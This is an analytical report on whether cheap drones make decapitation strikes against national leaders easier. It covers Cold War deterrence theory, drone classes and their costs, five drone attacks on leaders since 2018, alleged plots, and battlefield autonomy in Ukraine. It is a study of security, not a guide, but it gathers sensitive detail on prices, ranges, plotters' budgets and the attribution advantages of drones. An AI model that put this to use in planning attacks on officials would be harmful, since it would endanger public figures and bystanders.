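# Cheap Autonomous Drones and Decapitation Strikes on National Leaders

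## What is a decapitation strike, and why do cheap drones bear on it?

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill, capture or cut off the people who command a state or its forces. The attacker hopes to avoid a long fight against the state's army, since soldiers without orders may stop fighting or fight badly. Cold War strategists had in mind a nuclear missile strike that would destroy a government before it could order the launch of its own missiles. Officials and journalists now apply the term to conventional attacks too, such as the Israeli air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026.

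Killing a leader, capturing one and cutting one off from the armed forces require different means. To kill a leader, an attacker has to know where that person will be at a given moment and get a weapon there in time. The United States tried this at the start of its invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when it attacked a place where it believed Saddam Hussein was staying, but he survived. Capture requires people on the ground who can get in, hold the leader alive and get out. American troops invaded Panama in December 1989 and had its ruler, Manuel Noriega, in custody two weeks later. An attacker can also cut a leader off without killing them, by breaking their links to the forces. This happened in Iraq in 2003 too. The Iraqi army depended so heavily on approval from the top that, once the attack had disrupted communications, units struggled to make even simple moves on their own.

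Drones cannot arrest anyone, so cheap drones matter mainly for killing leaders or cutting them off from the forces they command. Killing a president causes a political shock, while cutting the link between a president and a nuclear force puts in doubt whether that force would ever fire. Deterrence theory has a few terms for this second problem.

### Command, retaliation and stability

Command and control means the people, procedures and communications that carry orders to armed forces. For a nuclear launch, these include the president, the officers who check that the order is genuine, and the radio link to a submarine. If any of these fails, the order does not arrive, no matter how many missiles the submarine carries.

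Assured retaliation is the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack. Owning weapons does not guarantee it, as the United States found in the 1950s. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 1954 that a Soviet first strike could destroy 85 percent of the American strategic bomber force, which sat at a few exposed bases. *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser 1986) recounts that when the bomber command staged a surprise alert a few years later to see how many aircraft would escape, none took off in time. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, states that stable deterrence depends on neither side being able to carry out a successful nuclear first strike.

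Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated instability with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same suspicion, so either may fire out of fear alone. Glasser points out that when waiting looks more dangerous than striking first, the same pressure can build between states that don't want to fight.

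A state may spread its weapons across submarines, silos and airfields so that no enemy could find them all, and still have only a handful of people who can order their use. An enemy who can reach those people with a decapitation strike threatens the whole force without destroying any of the weapons.

### Where the nuclear fear came from

American leaders discovered this weakness several times. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, judged the nuclear command system "highly vulnerable in almost every link", according to *The Three-Body Problem*, a history from CSBA, a Washington defence institute. Little had changed two decades later. In March 1982 Ronald Reagan watched an exercise in the White House Situation Room in which red dots, each marking a Soviet strike, spread until they covered a map of the United States. Thomas Reed, an aide who had arranged the briefings, later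 wrote that they helped convince Reagan that the country needed a way to keep a government working after a decapitation strike.

By then John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, had published the best-known statement of this fear, "Nuclear Decapitation", in the winter 1981–82 issue of *Foreign Policy*. He repeated the argument for a medical audience in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (1986). He argued that large numbers of individual weapons would probably survive an attack, but the organisations that manage them would not. He estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to disable the other's command system, and thought 1 percent would probably do. One percent of an arsenal of tens of thousands of warheads is a few hundred weapons.

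Steinbruner then asked how a military responds to knowing this. In peacetime its first concern is what outside observers call negative control, which means preventing anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. Strict negative control is dangerous in a severe crisis, however, because an enemy who destroys the central authority leaves the rest of the force waiting for permission that never comes. So militaries also practise positive control, which ensures that orders get out and that units obey them. A crisis shifts the balance towards positive control, partly through written alert procedures and partly through thousands of people responding to local circumstances, so no leader can know the full effect beforehand. He thought both superpowers badly wanted to avoid war, but that a threat to command gave each a "powerful incentive to initiate war" if it judged the threat unavoidable.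 In *Launch under Attack* (1984), Steinbruner treated the growing pressure to fire missiles on warning alone as a symptom of the same instability.

According to a paper from the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, the most credible judgement of the mid-1980s was that the United States would still have answered a Soviet first strike with massive retaliation, though perhaps less coherently. This is largely compatible with Steinbruner's claim that an attack could destroy coherent management, because a force without coherent management may still fire. An attacker who understood this would have had little reason to feel safe. But the defender's doubt about its own survival could still do harm by making it more inclined to shoot first.

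The Soviet side of the story centres on the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983. In *Answer on Pershing II* (30 December 1982), the head of the CIA's arms control staff told the agency's acting director that Moscow disliked the missile so much because of its range, flight time and accuracy. With a nominal range of 1,800 km, it could hit the western Soviet Union, which its predecessor could not. Soviet sites on the Polish border would first detect it 8 to 10 minutes before impact, a warning that "essentially is useless". It was also accurate enough to destroy buried command centres, so the Soviet Union's long investment in such bunkers would have been "in effect, wasted". The CIA officer thought that Moscow complained in public about range and flight time partly to hide its concern about the bunkers.

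It was less clear whether a Pershing II could reach Moscow. With a range of 1,800 km it could not, but the contractor had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km, which would have been enough. Because the Soviets knew of this claim, as the CIA officer noted, their planners had to allow for the longer range.

A secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence work, took Soviet leaders' fear of war seriously. It concluded that the United States might unwittingly have put relations "on a hair trigger", as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Moscow had expected new radars and satellites to give it 15 to 30 minutes of warning, but the Pershing II missile cut that to as little as eight, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped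 Into a Nuclear War*. Jones (2013), who has spent years obtaining the relevant files, reads them as showing that the Kremlin genuinely feared a full-scale war with the West in the autumn of 1983, when NATO rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Moscow's worries included a "surgical decapitation attack" on its leadership, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*.

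Other documents posted by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were making a show of alarm, "rattling their pots and pans", to stop the deployment. Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the fear was real or propaganda, and it could easily have been both. The National Security Archive (2018) reviewed Soviet-side sources and found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the confrontation had raised the risk of war by miscalculation. The KGB did set up an intelligence programme named "Nuclear Missile Attack", which suggests that the fear was at least partly real. The safest reading seems to be that a weapon threatening leaders at short notice made a nuclear power more nervous and more watchful without being fired.

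### What a cheap drone is

A cheap drone is an uncrewed aircraft that costs from a few hundred dollars to about $50,000 and usually flies once. The Pershing II was frightening because it was fast and accurate against bunkers. A cheap drone lacks that speed and the force to break a bunker, but it matters because its price is low and many people can obtain one.

The price fell because phones and other consumer goods made sensors and computing cheap. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), an article from the US Army War College, reports that a satellite positioning receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what the Army's portable set cost in 1980 and weighs about 0.03 percent as much. Similar declines in the cost and weight of cameras, batteries and processors gave armies weapons that are both accurate and plentiful, where commanders once had to choose between the two. Writers on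 the subject call this combination "precise mass" or "precision mass".

The smallest class is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a single operator guides to the target using video from an onboard camera. It costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Ukraine made perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. By January 2026 it had more than 160 manufacturers with a combined capacity of over 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Range used to be the main limit. A basic model flies about 19 km and more expensive ones about 70 km, but in July Euromaidan Press (2026) reported on a new one that flies 110 km and said an FPV drone suited to such distances costs around $500.

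The next class up is the mid-range drone, a category that barely had a name a few years ago. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives its range as 30 to 200 km and its cost as thousands of dollars. Software helps these drones home in on their targets, so the human operator has less to do and jamming the radio link is less effective. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 alone. The class is not sharply defined, and prices are of little use without a stated range. In a dispute over Ukrainian prices that LB.ua (2026) covered in August, a manufacturer's representative objected that a journalist had compared mid-range drones with one that flies 600 km, which the defence ministry's scheme classifies as long-range.

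One-way attack drones cover the long distances. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has adapted and now builds itself. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, uses data to December 2024 and puts the Shahed's price at about $35,000, its range at 2,000 km and its explosive payload at 40 kg. Ukraine's FP-1 starts at about $50,000. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $50,000 drone just did what only $500,000 munitions could* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has credited upgraded drones from the same maker with a range of 3,000 km. A basic one-way attack drone needs no pilot in flight because it flies to a location its crew chose beforehand, so it is better suited to hitting a refinery or a palace than a person who moves about.

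Each hit also costs much more than a single drone. CSIS found that fewer than one Shahed in ten struck its target, which works out at more than $350,000 per hit. Even so, its analysts rated the Shahed the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal.

None of these classes is generally autonomous in the strict sense of selecting and attacking targets without further human input after activation. When software steers the drone, it mostly provides terminal guidance, which means flying the last stretch to a target that a person has picked.

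### What changes when the weapon is cheap

Decapitation strikes used to require the resources of a capable state. The American drone that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020 was a large military aircraft of a type that costs tens of millions of dollars, and it was supported by an air force and an intelligence service. Cruise missiles and strike aircraft are out of reach for most armed groups and many governments. The cheaper alternative was an agent with a gun or a bomb, who had to get close to the target and would probably be killed or captured.

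The claim is that cheap drones lower the price of an attempt on a leader, allow more actors to make one, and may hide who did it.

The claim about price is the easiest to accept, but it covers only the weapon. Davis calculates that one Javelin, the American infantry's guided anti-tank missile, costs as much as more than 130 FPV drones, so drones are still much cheaper per hit even if nine in ten fail. But killing a particular person also requires learning where that person will be, and Israel's air strikes on Khamenei relied on two of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies. A $400 drone doesn't reduce the cost of that intelligence, though an attacker may not need it if the leader's public schedule gives the location.

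More actors can now get drones because they are cheap and much of the hardware is sold commercially. Distance also protects targets less than it did. In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. A militia may not be able to do what a wartime state with a large drone industry can. The number of actors who could attempt a decapitation strike has surely grown, but it is much harder to tell how many could succeed.

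Drones differ most from the Pershing II in attribution, the work of finding out who carried out an attack. Satellites and radars can detect a ballistic missile as it rises and trace it to its launch site. Davis observes that dust and heat reveal the crew of even a Javelin, while a drone pilot can work unseen from a trench or deep inside a city. Investigators can still trace parts and software from the wreckage, and a short-range drone must have been launched nearby, but the investigation takes days or weeks. A government that had just lost its president might feel it had only hours to respond, and it would probably first suspect the state it already feared most.

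## Have cheap drones killed or nearly killed national leaders?

As of early December 2026, no cheap drone is publicly known to have killed a sitting head of state or government. But at least five times since 2018, drones have exploded at a leader's home or office or at a ceremony the leader was attending. The attacks were in Caracas, Baghdad, Moscow, eastern Sudan and the Israeli town of Caesarea. The worst injury to any of the five leaders was a cut to the hand. Governments have announced other plots, some well documented and some hard to believe.

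### Five attacks

On 4 August 2018, two commercial drones (three by some accounts) exploded near Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, as he addressed a National Guard parade in Caracas. The drones were of a type that sold for roughly $5,000 and that film crews use to lift heavy cameras. The explosions injured seven or eight soldiers but not Maduro. His interior minister said guards had jammed one drone and the other had lost control and hit an apartment building. A little-known group of dissident soldiers claimed responsibility and said marksmen had shot the drones down.

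Some firefighters at the scene blamed a gas explosion in an apartment. That became harder to believe in 2019, when a man who said he had helped organise the attack showed CNN phone videos of the preparations. People still disagree about who ordered the attack. Maduro accused Colombia's outgoing president, who denied it. Venezuelan courts later jailed Juan Requesens, an opposition lawmaker whose supporters say the state forced him to confess on video.

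The Iraqi prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, had a narrower escape on 7 November 2021, when small drones attacked his house in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone while he was inside. The blast wounded at least six of his guards, and al-Kadhimi appeared on television soon afterwards with a bandage on his wrist. The interior ministry first said that there were three drones and that guards had shot down two. A later official inquiry described only two drones and said that one of their bombs had failed to explode. Nobody claimed the attack. Suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias, whose political allies had just lost seats in an election, and Iraqi security officials told Reuters that the drones and explosives were Iranian-made. The militias denied involvement, and some of their supporters suggested that al-Kadhimi had staged the attack.

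Two drones reached the Kremlin in the early hours of 3 May 2023 and exploded over the dome of the Senate Palace, which houses the president's offices. Russia called this a Ukrainian attempt to kill Vladimir Putin and said electronic defences had disabled both drones. Putin was not in the building, nobody was hurt, and the damage was slight. Zelenskyy denied that Ukraine had attacked Putin or Moscow, and some Western analysts suspected Russia had staged the incident. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies thought a Ukrainian special military or intelligence unit was probably responsible, though they did not know whether Zelenskyy had approved the attack. Even if they were right, it looks more like a demonstration than a serious attempt on Putin's life, because the drones exploded at night over an empty office.

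On 31 July 2024, two drones struck a graduation ceremony at an army base in Gebeit, in eastern Sudan, which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan was attending. Al-Burhan commands the army and has been Sudan's de facto head of state since 2019. The army said that the attack killed five people and left him unhurt. The army was fighting a civil war against the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, but an adviser to the group denied responsibility for the attack.

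The attack on Benjamin Netanyahu's private house is the only one of the five that a known organisation has claimed. On 19 October 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, sent three drones across the border. Israeli forces shot down two, and the third flew about 70 km to Caesarea and hit the house, damaging a bedroom window but not getting through it. The prime minister and his wife were away. Netanyahu accused "Iran's proxy Hezbollah" of trying to assassinate them both, and a Hezbollah spokesman claimed the attack three days later.

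In two of the five attacks, the drones reached a building that the leader was not in. In the other three, Maduro and al-Burhan were at outdoor military ceremonies, where an attacker could find them without secret intelligence, and al-Kadhimi was at home. Luck, jamming, gunfire and poor weapons each seem to have contributed to their survival, but nobody outside the investigations can say how much.

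A cheap drone can kill a senior official at a military parade. In January 2019 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, flew an explosive drone at a parade on the al-Anad air base, where commanders of the rival, internationally recognised government were sitting on a stand. The chief of military intelligence, Mohammad Saleh Tamah, died of his wounds a few days later. He ranked well below a national leader and probably had far less protection.

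### Russia's claim about Valdai

On 29 December 2025 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukraine had sent 91 long-range drones overnight against Putin's residence at Valdai, a heavily defended estate between Moscow and St Petersburg. He said Russian forces had shot them all down and nobody was hurt. He also said Russia would retaliate and reconsider its position in the peace talks. The Kremlin declined to say where Putin had been that night.

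Zelenskyy called the story a fabrication meant to undermine negotiations and justify new strikes on Kyiv. He had met Trump in Florida the day before to discuss a peace plan. Putin told Trump about the alleged attack by telephone, and Trump at first said he was very angry about it. On 31 December, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had found no attempt on Putin or any of his residences. The agency assessed that Ukraine had been aiming at a military target in the same region but not close to the estate.

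Russia's defence ministry then published a map of flight paths and a video of a wrecked drone in the snow, and its military intelligence service gave an American attaché a component as proof of the target. Trump told reporters on 4 January that he didn't believe the strike had happened. Ukraine certainly had drones that could fly that far, and Russia may well have shot some down over the region that night. But the evidence that anyone aimed them at Putin comes entirely from Russia, which clearly stood to benefit from the claim in the talks, and the United States rejected the claim even though its president was inclined to believe Putin at the time. Counting Valdai as an attempted decapitation strike therefore makes little sense.

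An earlier Russian claim is even less well supported. In May 2025 an air defence commander, Yuri Dashkin, told state television that Putin's helicopter had been in the middle of a Ukrainian drone attack during a visit to the Kursk region. Russia published no evidence that Ukraine knew Putin was aboard.

### Plots that investigators say they stopped

In several other cases, no drone took off. The head of Ukraine's security service, Vasyl Maliuk, said in June 2025 that Ukrainian and Polish agents had foiled a Russian plan to kill Zelenskyy at Rzeszów airport in Poland. He said the plotters had considered using an FPV drone or a sniper. In October 2025, Belgian police arrested three young people in Antwerp over a suspected jihadist plot against politicians, including Prime Minister Bart De Wever. Police found a home-made explosive device that did not work, and prosecutors said there were signs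 that the group wanted to attach a bomb to a drone.

Much more is public about an alleged plot to attack an evening of Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) cage fighting at the White House on 14 June 2026, Trump's 80th birthday. Two days later, the FBI alleged in court papers that a group had planned to strike the north side of the White House with explosive drones and drive the guests towards an exit, where snipers would shoot at politicians and others as they fled (Goudsward 2026, *FBI says it thwarted plot to use drones, snipers*, Reuters). The five people charged at that point seemed to believe in anti-government conspiracy theories and were angry about the handling of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump attended the fights, which went ahead without incident.

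The FBI learned of the threat on 10 June, according to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot to Attack and Kill*. Agents interviewed one suspect the next day, searched the homes of others on 13 June and made arrests in four states over the weekend. A mother's tip helped unravel the plot, according to an affidavit described in the Washington Examiner's *Mother’s tip helped unravel White House UFC drone plot*. In a group chat, one of the accused had allegedly asked the others to pitch in because "$1300 gets us the drones and the charges". Another had allegedly written that he had one drone and was working on more.

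DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reviewed the complaints and found that the drones were the least developed part of the plan. Agents had seized rifles, body armour and thousands of rounds of ammunition, but prosecutors described no finished explosive drone. The plan in the chats required fifteen people in five teams, but the first complaints named only five suspects.

The case has since grown, and in July a grand jury indicted eight men. One is an alleged sniper who was still looking for a ride to Washington after the first arrest. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026) lists the president, the vice president, the prime minister of Israel and Elon Musk among the intended victims. These are allegations, and all eight men are presumed innocent. If prosecutors are right, the men meant to kill with guns and wanted drones mainly to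 start a panic. Their budget shows how little money such a group believes it needs, but not whether the drones would have worked.

### The reported Iranian plot against Trump

The claim that drew the most attention in November 2026 has much less public evidence behind it. On 14 November, the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom reported that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had given the CIA information about Iranian plans to kill Trump and senior members of his administration, possibly with explosive drones. The article cited unnamed senior Israeli and American officials. *Trump Curtails Public Events Amid Iranian Threats* (Mendoza, 2026) identifies Danny Zaken as the article's author.

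The retellings do not make clear who found the plot. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN THREAT* (2026), a detailed English summary, first says that Mossad supplied the intelligence, but later says that American agencies asked Israel to help verify information about possible Iranian plots and that Mossad confirmed it was credible. In the second version, the Americans already had their own lead, which would make the warning more convincing. Israel Hayom also said that another Western service had corroborated the information. But none of the accounts gave a date, a place or any operational detail, according to EconoTimes' *Mullin Says Daily Presidential Briefings Cover Iran-Related Threats* (2026).

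American officials confirmed the general danger but not the reported plot. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Fox News on 15 November that Iran comes up in the president's briefings every day. He described Trump and his family as "target number one" and said that the authorities were ready for drones, but he called the warnings "aspirational threats from Iran". According to EconoTimes, neither the CIA nor the White House had publicly confirmed the plot at that point, and nor had Iran.

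On 16 November a White House spokesperson went further and said there were currently "no credible threats to the homeland" (Backus, 2026, *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report*). The spokesperson was responding to a different story, in which CNN cited seven American officials on possible Iranian plans for a radioactive or chemical attack in Washington. The statement is broad enough to cover the drone plot but does not directly deny it. CNN's sources disagreed about how credible the intelligence was, and people familiar with it described the planning as a way to give Iran options. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether he feared Iranian drones, he joked, "if they get me, you're gone too".

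Israel Hayom reported that Trump had cut back his outdoor appearances since the midterm elections and that his guards had brought more counter-drone equipment to his events. It also linked the warning to three cabinet members' moves to military bases, but that link is doubtful for some of them. Backus writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent moved after threats from Iran, but that he was the third to move, after Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. Backus also writes that the attorney general had already been living on a base for months.

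Iran has a strong motive. It has wanted revenge on Trump since the killing of Soleimani in 2020, and much more so since the killing of Khamenei. An adviser to Khamenei publicly threatened Trump with a drone attack in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Adviser to Iranian Ayatollah Khamenei threatens drone attack against Trump*. But such a threat is easy to make, and a motive does not show that Iran had people and drones in place.

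The source also calls for caution. In July 2026 Israel warned of an Iranian plot to kill Trump, and in response the Secret Service smuggled him out of Turkey after a NATO summit. He boarded Air Force One in Ankara, left it unseen in an airport catering truck and flew to Britain on another aircraft. CIA analysts had not found the intelligence compelling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CIA had ‘low confidence’ in Iranian threat before Trump switched planes* (2026). Some American officials thought Israel had shared it partly to influence Trump's decisions. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported similar doubts in July and said that the United States had not itself vetted the warning. Neither account describes a drone as part of the alleged plot.

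The November story appeared at a similarly sensitive moment. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, the intelligence hardened Trump's position towards Tehran and became another obstacle to an agreement. Israel had reason to welcome that result, so evidence from another source would be useful, though Israel's interest does not make the warning false. So far the drone plot is an allegation from unnamed officials, and no government has publicly confirmed it. It has still had an effect, because bodyguards have to act even on warnings that an analyst would rate as weak.

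### How leaders have actually died

The successful killings of recent years relied on more capable weapons than cheap drones, or on people at close range. The American drone that killed Soleimani could circle for hours and fire guided missiles. Israel killed Khamenei using combat aircraft and some American intelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August 2025, Israeli aircraft also killed Ahmed al-Rahawi, the prime minister of the Houthi government in Yemen, and several of his ministers. Few countries recognise that government, but his death is probably the closest recent case to an air strike killing a sitting prime minister. American special forces seized Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, in a raid that involved more than a hundred aircraft.

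Guns have also done more harm to national leaders than cheap drones have. In July 2021, gunmen killed Jovenel Moïse, the president of Haiti, in his bedroom. A lone attacker shot and badly wounded the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, in May 2024. Two months later, a gunman hit Trump, then a candidate, in the ear at a rally in Pennsylvania. The gunman had flown his own small drone near the site beforehand, but he attacked with a rifle.

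Far more people have guns and know how to use them than have explosive drones, so none of this proves that a gun is the better weapon for killing a leader. A drone's main attraction is that its pilot can stay at a distance and perhaps escape. Drones probably add most to the danger from governments and organised groups, because they usually care about escaping, while many lone attackers don't seem to.

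### How far the record can be trusted

Most of these cases became public because a government, a police force or an armed group disclosed them. Failed attempts can easily go unreported. If a drone crashes in a field on its way to a palace, the guards may never learn of it, and if they jam one, they may keep quiet to protect their methods. In April 2015, staff at the Japanese prime minister's office found a drone on the roof carrying a trace of radioactive sand. A protester against nuclear power had landed it there about two weeks earlier. By late July 2026, the US Secret Service had dealt with 10,000 threat-related cases that year, according to ABC News' *'Off the charts': Secret Service director says threat environment most challenging* (2026). The public hears about a handful of these and cannot know how many involved a drone.

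Governments that gain by announcing a plot can cause the opposite error. Maduro used the Caracas attack against the opposition, and Russia used the Valdai claim in negotiations. Security agencies have budgets to defend, and the first numbers they give out can be too high. DroneXL noted, when correcting its own story, that anonymous officials initially spoke of 23 people in the UFC case. Prosecutors had charged eight by July. But a plot can be real even if a government gains from publicising it. Hezbollah did send the drone to Netanyahu's house, although he had strong reasons to dramatise the incident.

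Both errors affect the count of attempts much more than the count of deaths. A state could hide a failed attack for years, but it would struggle to hide for long that a drone had killed its president. The count of zero deaths is therefore fairly reliable, but we can infer little from it about how likely an attack is to succeed. If each of the five attacks independently had the same chance *p* of killing the leader, the probability that all five would fail is (1 − *p*)⁵, which drops below 5 percent only once *p* is above about 45 percent. Five failures are therefore compatible with a 40 percent chance of killing the leader in each attack.

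If another fifty attempts had failed in secret, the same calculation would lower the upper limit to about 5 percent. Leaders would then face many more attacks than the public knows about, each with a much smaller chance of success. Counting invented plots as failed attacks would make drones seem less deadly than they are. Assuming equal odds is also generous, since two of the five leaders were not there. The attacks also took place between 2018 and 2024, mostly with cruder drones than those Ukraine and Russia were building by the million in 2026.

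## How autonomous are the drones, and does autonomy help against a protected person?

Many of the drones that Ukraine and Russia now build can do part of a pilot's job. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, uses the American military's idea of autonomy, in which a system reaches its goals with little or no supervision in complex, unpredictable conditions. It found nothing on the Ukrainian battlefield that met this standard, but it did find software that handled separate parts of a flight. That software has since become common.

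### From finding the way to choosing a target

The first part of autonomy is navigation. Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which the Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam or fake. A drone with visual navigation instead compares the ground below it with stored satellite pictures. Long-range drones were doing this by early 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that its mid-range drones increasingly do it too, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. People still have to decide where the drone goes. One operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone, told CSIS that before each mission he received a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he never met.

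Recognition software sorts objects in the camera image by type. One Ukrainian product distinguishes between infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. Accounts of how well such software works differ widely. CSIS was told that it typically recognises targets from about 1 km away in combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that, two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that FPV cameras could not recognise targets from 500 metres. Both accounts could be true, because cameras vary and cheap ones capture little detail. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* cites an officer in Ukraine's drone forces who said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots had spotted. Russian troops have also painted zebra stripes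 on vehicles to confuse the software.

Terminal guidance takes over once a person has picked the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software flies the last 500 metres. The pilot selected a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the car by itself. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera. Terminal guidance helps because pilots often lose their radio link near the target. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones in Operation Spider's Web relied on AI when they lost their signal.

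Ukrainian forces now use all of this routinely, though not on every drone. It is much less clear how often software chooses a target without a human.

Mid-range drones are hard to classify as either autonomous or human-controlled. The defence ministry says an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where onboard software takes over, looks for military equipment, marks a target and dives. If nobody approves the marked target, the drone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, even though a person chose the area. CSIS wrote in 2025 that humans still made the decisions to attack, and The Fourth Law told NPR in October 2026 that humans select its drones' targets. Neither statement establishes whether a person approves the targets of other companies' drones.

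A few reports describe drones that clearly chose their own targets. A Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut in which drones lost contact with their operators, searched an area and attacked what they found. The developers later found wrecked vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there, according to Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*. This may have been the first time such a weapon killed anyone. But the account comes from a developer, and soldiers found dead in a combat zone may have been killed by other weapons. The date is also uncertain, because Kokhanovskyi placed the trial about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

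The Institute for the Study of War relayed a report in 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was still flying them in test groups of two to six. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator, and cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using its daytime raids on Ukrainian cities to calibrate the guidance. An adviser to Zelenskyy said that drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Such strikes endanger everyone in the city but are a poor way to kill one particular person.

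After more than a dozen interviews, Euromaidan Press concluded that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet", but one of the developers it interviewed said both sides already had the capability and were not using it widely. The disagreement seems to be mainly about reliability. An army may have a drone that can choose a target in a trial and still not trust it near its own soldiers.

### How the evidence changed

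The best-known figures on what autonomy achieves come from CSIS, which reported that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS described this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but those ranges imply an improvement of between 3.5 times (70 ÷ 20) and 8 times (80 ÷ 10). The figures are evidently rough estimates from interviews, not measurements.

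The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the same software would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses this higher initial rate and gives a similar final rate of about 80 percent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting ordinary soldiers do what only good pilots could do before. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

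"Success" is also a loose term here. Operators expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually meant hitting the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials, who wanted foreign support, and manufacturers, who wanted customers, so both had reasons to describe the technology at its best. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, appears in the CSIS study and in reporting by both NPR and the Kyiv Independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He told NPR that superior technology can make a force "10,000 times more effective". The Kyiv Independent reports a more modest goal of multiplying Ukraine's FPV forces by 100 through full autonomy. No published hit rate comes close to supporting either number.

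Three months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. A manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked poorly on front-line drones. His criticism deserves some weight because a manufacturer gains little by criticising its own kind of product. Video from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris. Both armies were putting more effort into drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which are a simpler answer to jamming.

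The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. CSIS described how well the software worked for those who had it, while the Institute for the Study of War examined how many had it. Even by CSIS's count, few drones were AI-enhanced. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

That share has since grown quickly. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI targeting spread on a large scale to FPV drones in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. The mid-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly that spring. In August the defence ministry said that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on AI drones and that it wanted machine vision on every drone at the front (ForUA, *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, 2026).

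The Hornet is a mid-range drone that can fly more than 200 km. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. That is as many as the whole batch of AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024. But the figure comes from one unnamed defence source, and it counts drones used, not targets hit. A high number helps Ukraine show its backers that the campaign is worth funding. It also benefits the American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, which grew out of a venture founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

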